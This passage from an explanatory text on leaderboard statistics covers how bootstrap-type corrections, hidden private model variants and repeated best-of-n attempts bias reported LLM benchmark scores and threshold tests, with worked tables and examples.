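| Ordinary bootstrap | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Sample splitting | +0.06 | 1.64 |
| Empirical Bayes | +1.10 | 1.75 |

Sample splitting removed more of the bias, but its corrections varied more, so its typical error was larger. Even the best method left a typical error of 1.55 points, because the correction mostly removes the systematic part of the error and not the ordinary uncertainty of a 500-task test.

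The method can also subtract too much. In a simulation with two models whose true scores were 50% and 60%, the better one almost always scored higher and the true bias was below 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18 points on average. On the airline part of Tau2-Bench, which has only 50 tasks, the average error in the split-half test was 4.35 points, but the method subtracted 5.94. But on LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, the correction was 3.2 points too small.

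No rule guarantees a good choice of m. A small m works well when many models are tied, but it makes real differences look like luck. In simulations with models ranging from closely to widely spaced, the exponent of 0.9 gave errors within 8% of those from the best choice of m. When 100 models were exactly tied, its errors were about 50% larger than those from the best choice.

### Variants that never reached the leaderboard

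Resampling can correct only for selection among the models in the table. If a developer tests 27 variants privately and submits the best, the table contains one model from that developer. If that model is far ahead of every other entry, the bootstrap will make almost no correction, even though the score may be two standard errors too high. Xu and colleagues list selective reporting among the biases that their method does not address.

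An analyst without the private results can still calculate how many hidden variants a claim could survive. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, start from the published lead of one model over another, divided by its standard error. They then calculate how often the best of k variants would show a lead at least that large by luck if none of them were really better than the rival. The claim survives k variants if this would happen no more than 5% of the time.

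The correction needed depends on how strongly the variants' scores are correlated. In Yang and Chen's scenarios, 27 correlated variants required the same safety margin as 5 to 19 independent ones. The relevant correlation is between the scores used to rank models on the leaderboard, and it can be much lower than the overlap in individual answers suggests. In one family of five fine-tuned models, the correlation was about 0.90 across individual answers but 0.46 for overall scores. The overall score gave equal weight to a large and a small benchmark, and most of its random variation came from the small one, on which the variants differed more.

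Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 leads between neighbouring models from different developers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. Given ordinary sampling error, 391 of the leads were too small to be convincing even if the developer had tested only one variant, so hidden selection matters for at most three.

The leader's advantage, at 2.61 standard errors, was one of the three exceptions. With correlations of 0.42 to 0.56 between variants, it would survive a correction for as many as 13 to 17 hidden variants. To survive a correction for 27, it would need a correlation of at least 0.69, or 0.85 after allowing for uncertainty in the method's other estimates. Nobody outside the company can measure that correlation. Yang and Chen chose 27 because of the Meta case on Chatbot Arena, but they have no evidence that any developer on the Open LLM Leaderboard tested that many.

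The method also assumes that the developer fixed its set of variants in advance, so it does not cover a developer that uses each result to train the next variant to do better on the same test. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboard operators ask for the number of variants and a record of how the developer fixed the set.

### Repeated attempts at a threshold

Choosing the best result also weakens the evidence from a pass. Suppose a variant's true score is one standard error below the threshold. It will pass a single test 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of ten independent tries passes is:

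1 − 0.84^10 ≈ 82%

The table shows the same calculation for other true scores.

| True score relative to the threshold | One try | Ten tries | 27 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors below | 2% | 21% | 46% |
| 1 standard error below | 16% | 82% | 99% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 1 standard error above | 84% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

With one try, a model one standard error above the threshold is 5.3 times as likely to pass as a model one standard error below it. With ten tries, the stronger model is only 1.2 times as likely to pass at least once, so a pass hardly helps a reader tell the two apart. A pass is less misleading when the tries are correlated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the weaker model's chance of passing at least once in ten tries falls from 82% to about 54%.

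An analyst who knows the number of tries, n, can use the earlier likelihood factor for a pass, 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of passing a single try. That chance depends on how far the model's true score is above or below the threshold.

In the running example, with a measurement error of 3 points, about 63 of the 200 models would pass a threshold of 60 on a single try. If developers gave every model ten tries and announced only the best result, about 97 would pass. An analyst who assumed one try per model would then estimate the group mean at 59.6 instead of 55. This error of 4.6 points is how far the best of ten results is expected to exceed a model's average result. Reporting the best of ten therefore has about the same effect on the estimate as lowering the threshold from 60 to 55.4.

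The same problem affects danger tests in the opposite direction. If a developer repeats a test ten times and reports only the lowest score, a model whose true score is one standard error above the danger threshold has an 82% chance of being cleared.
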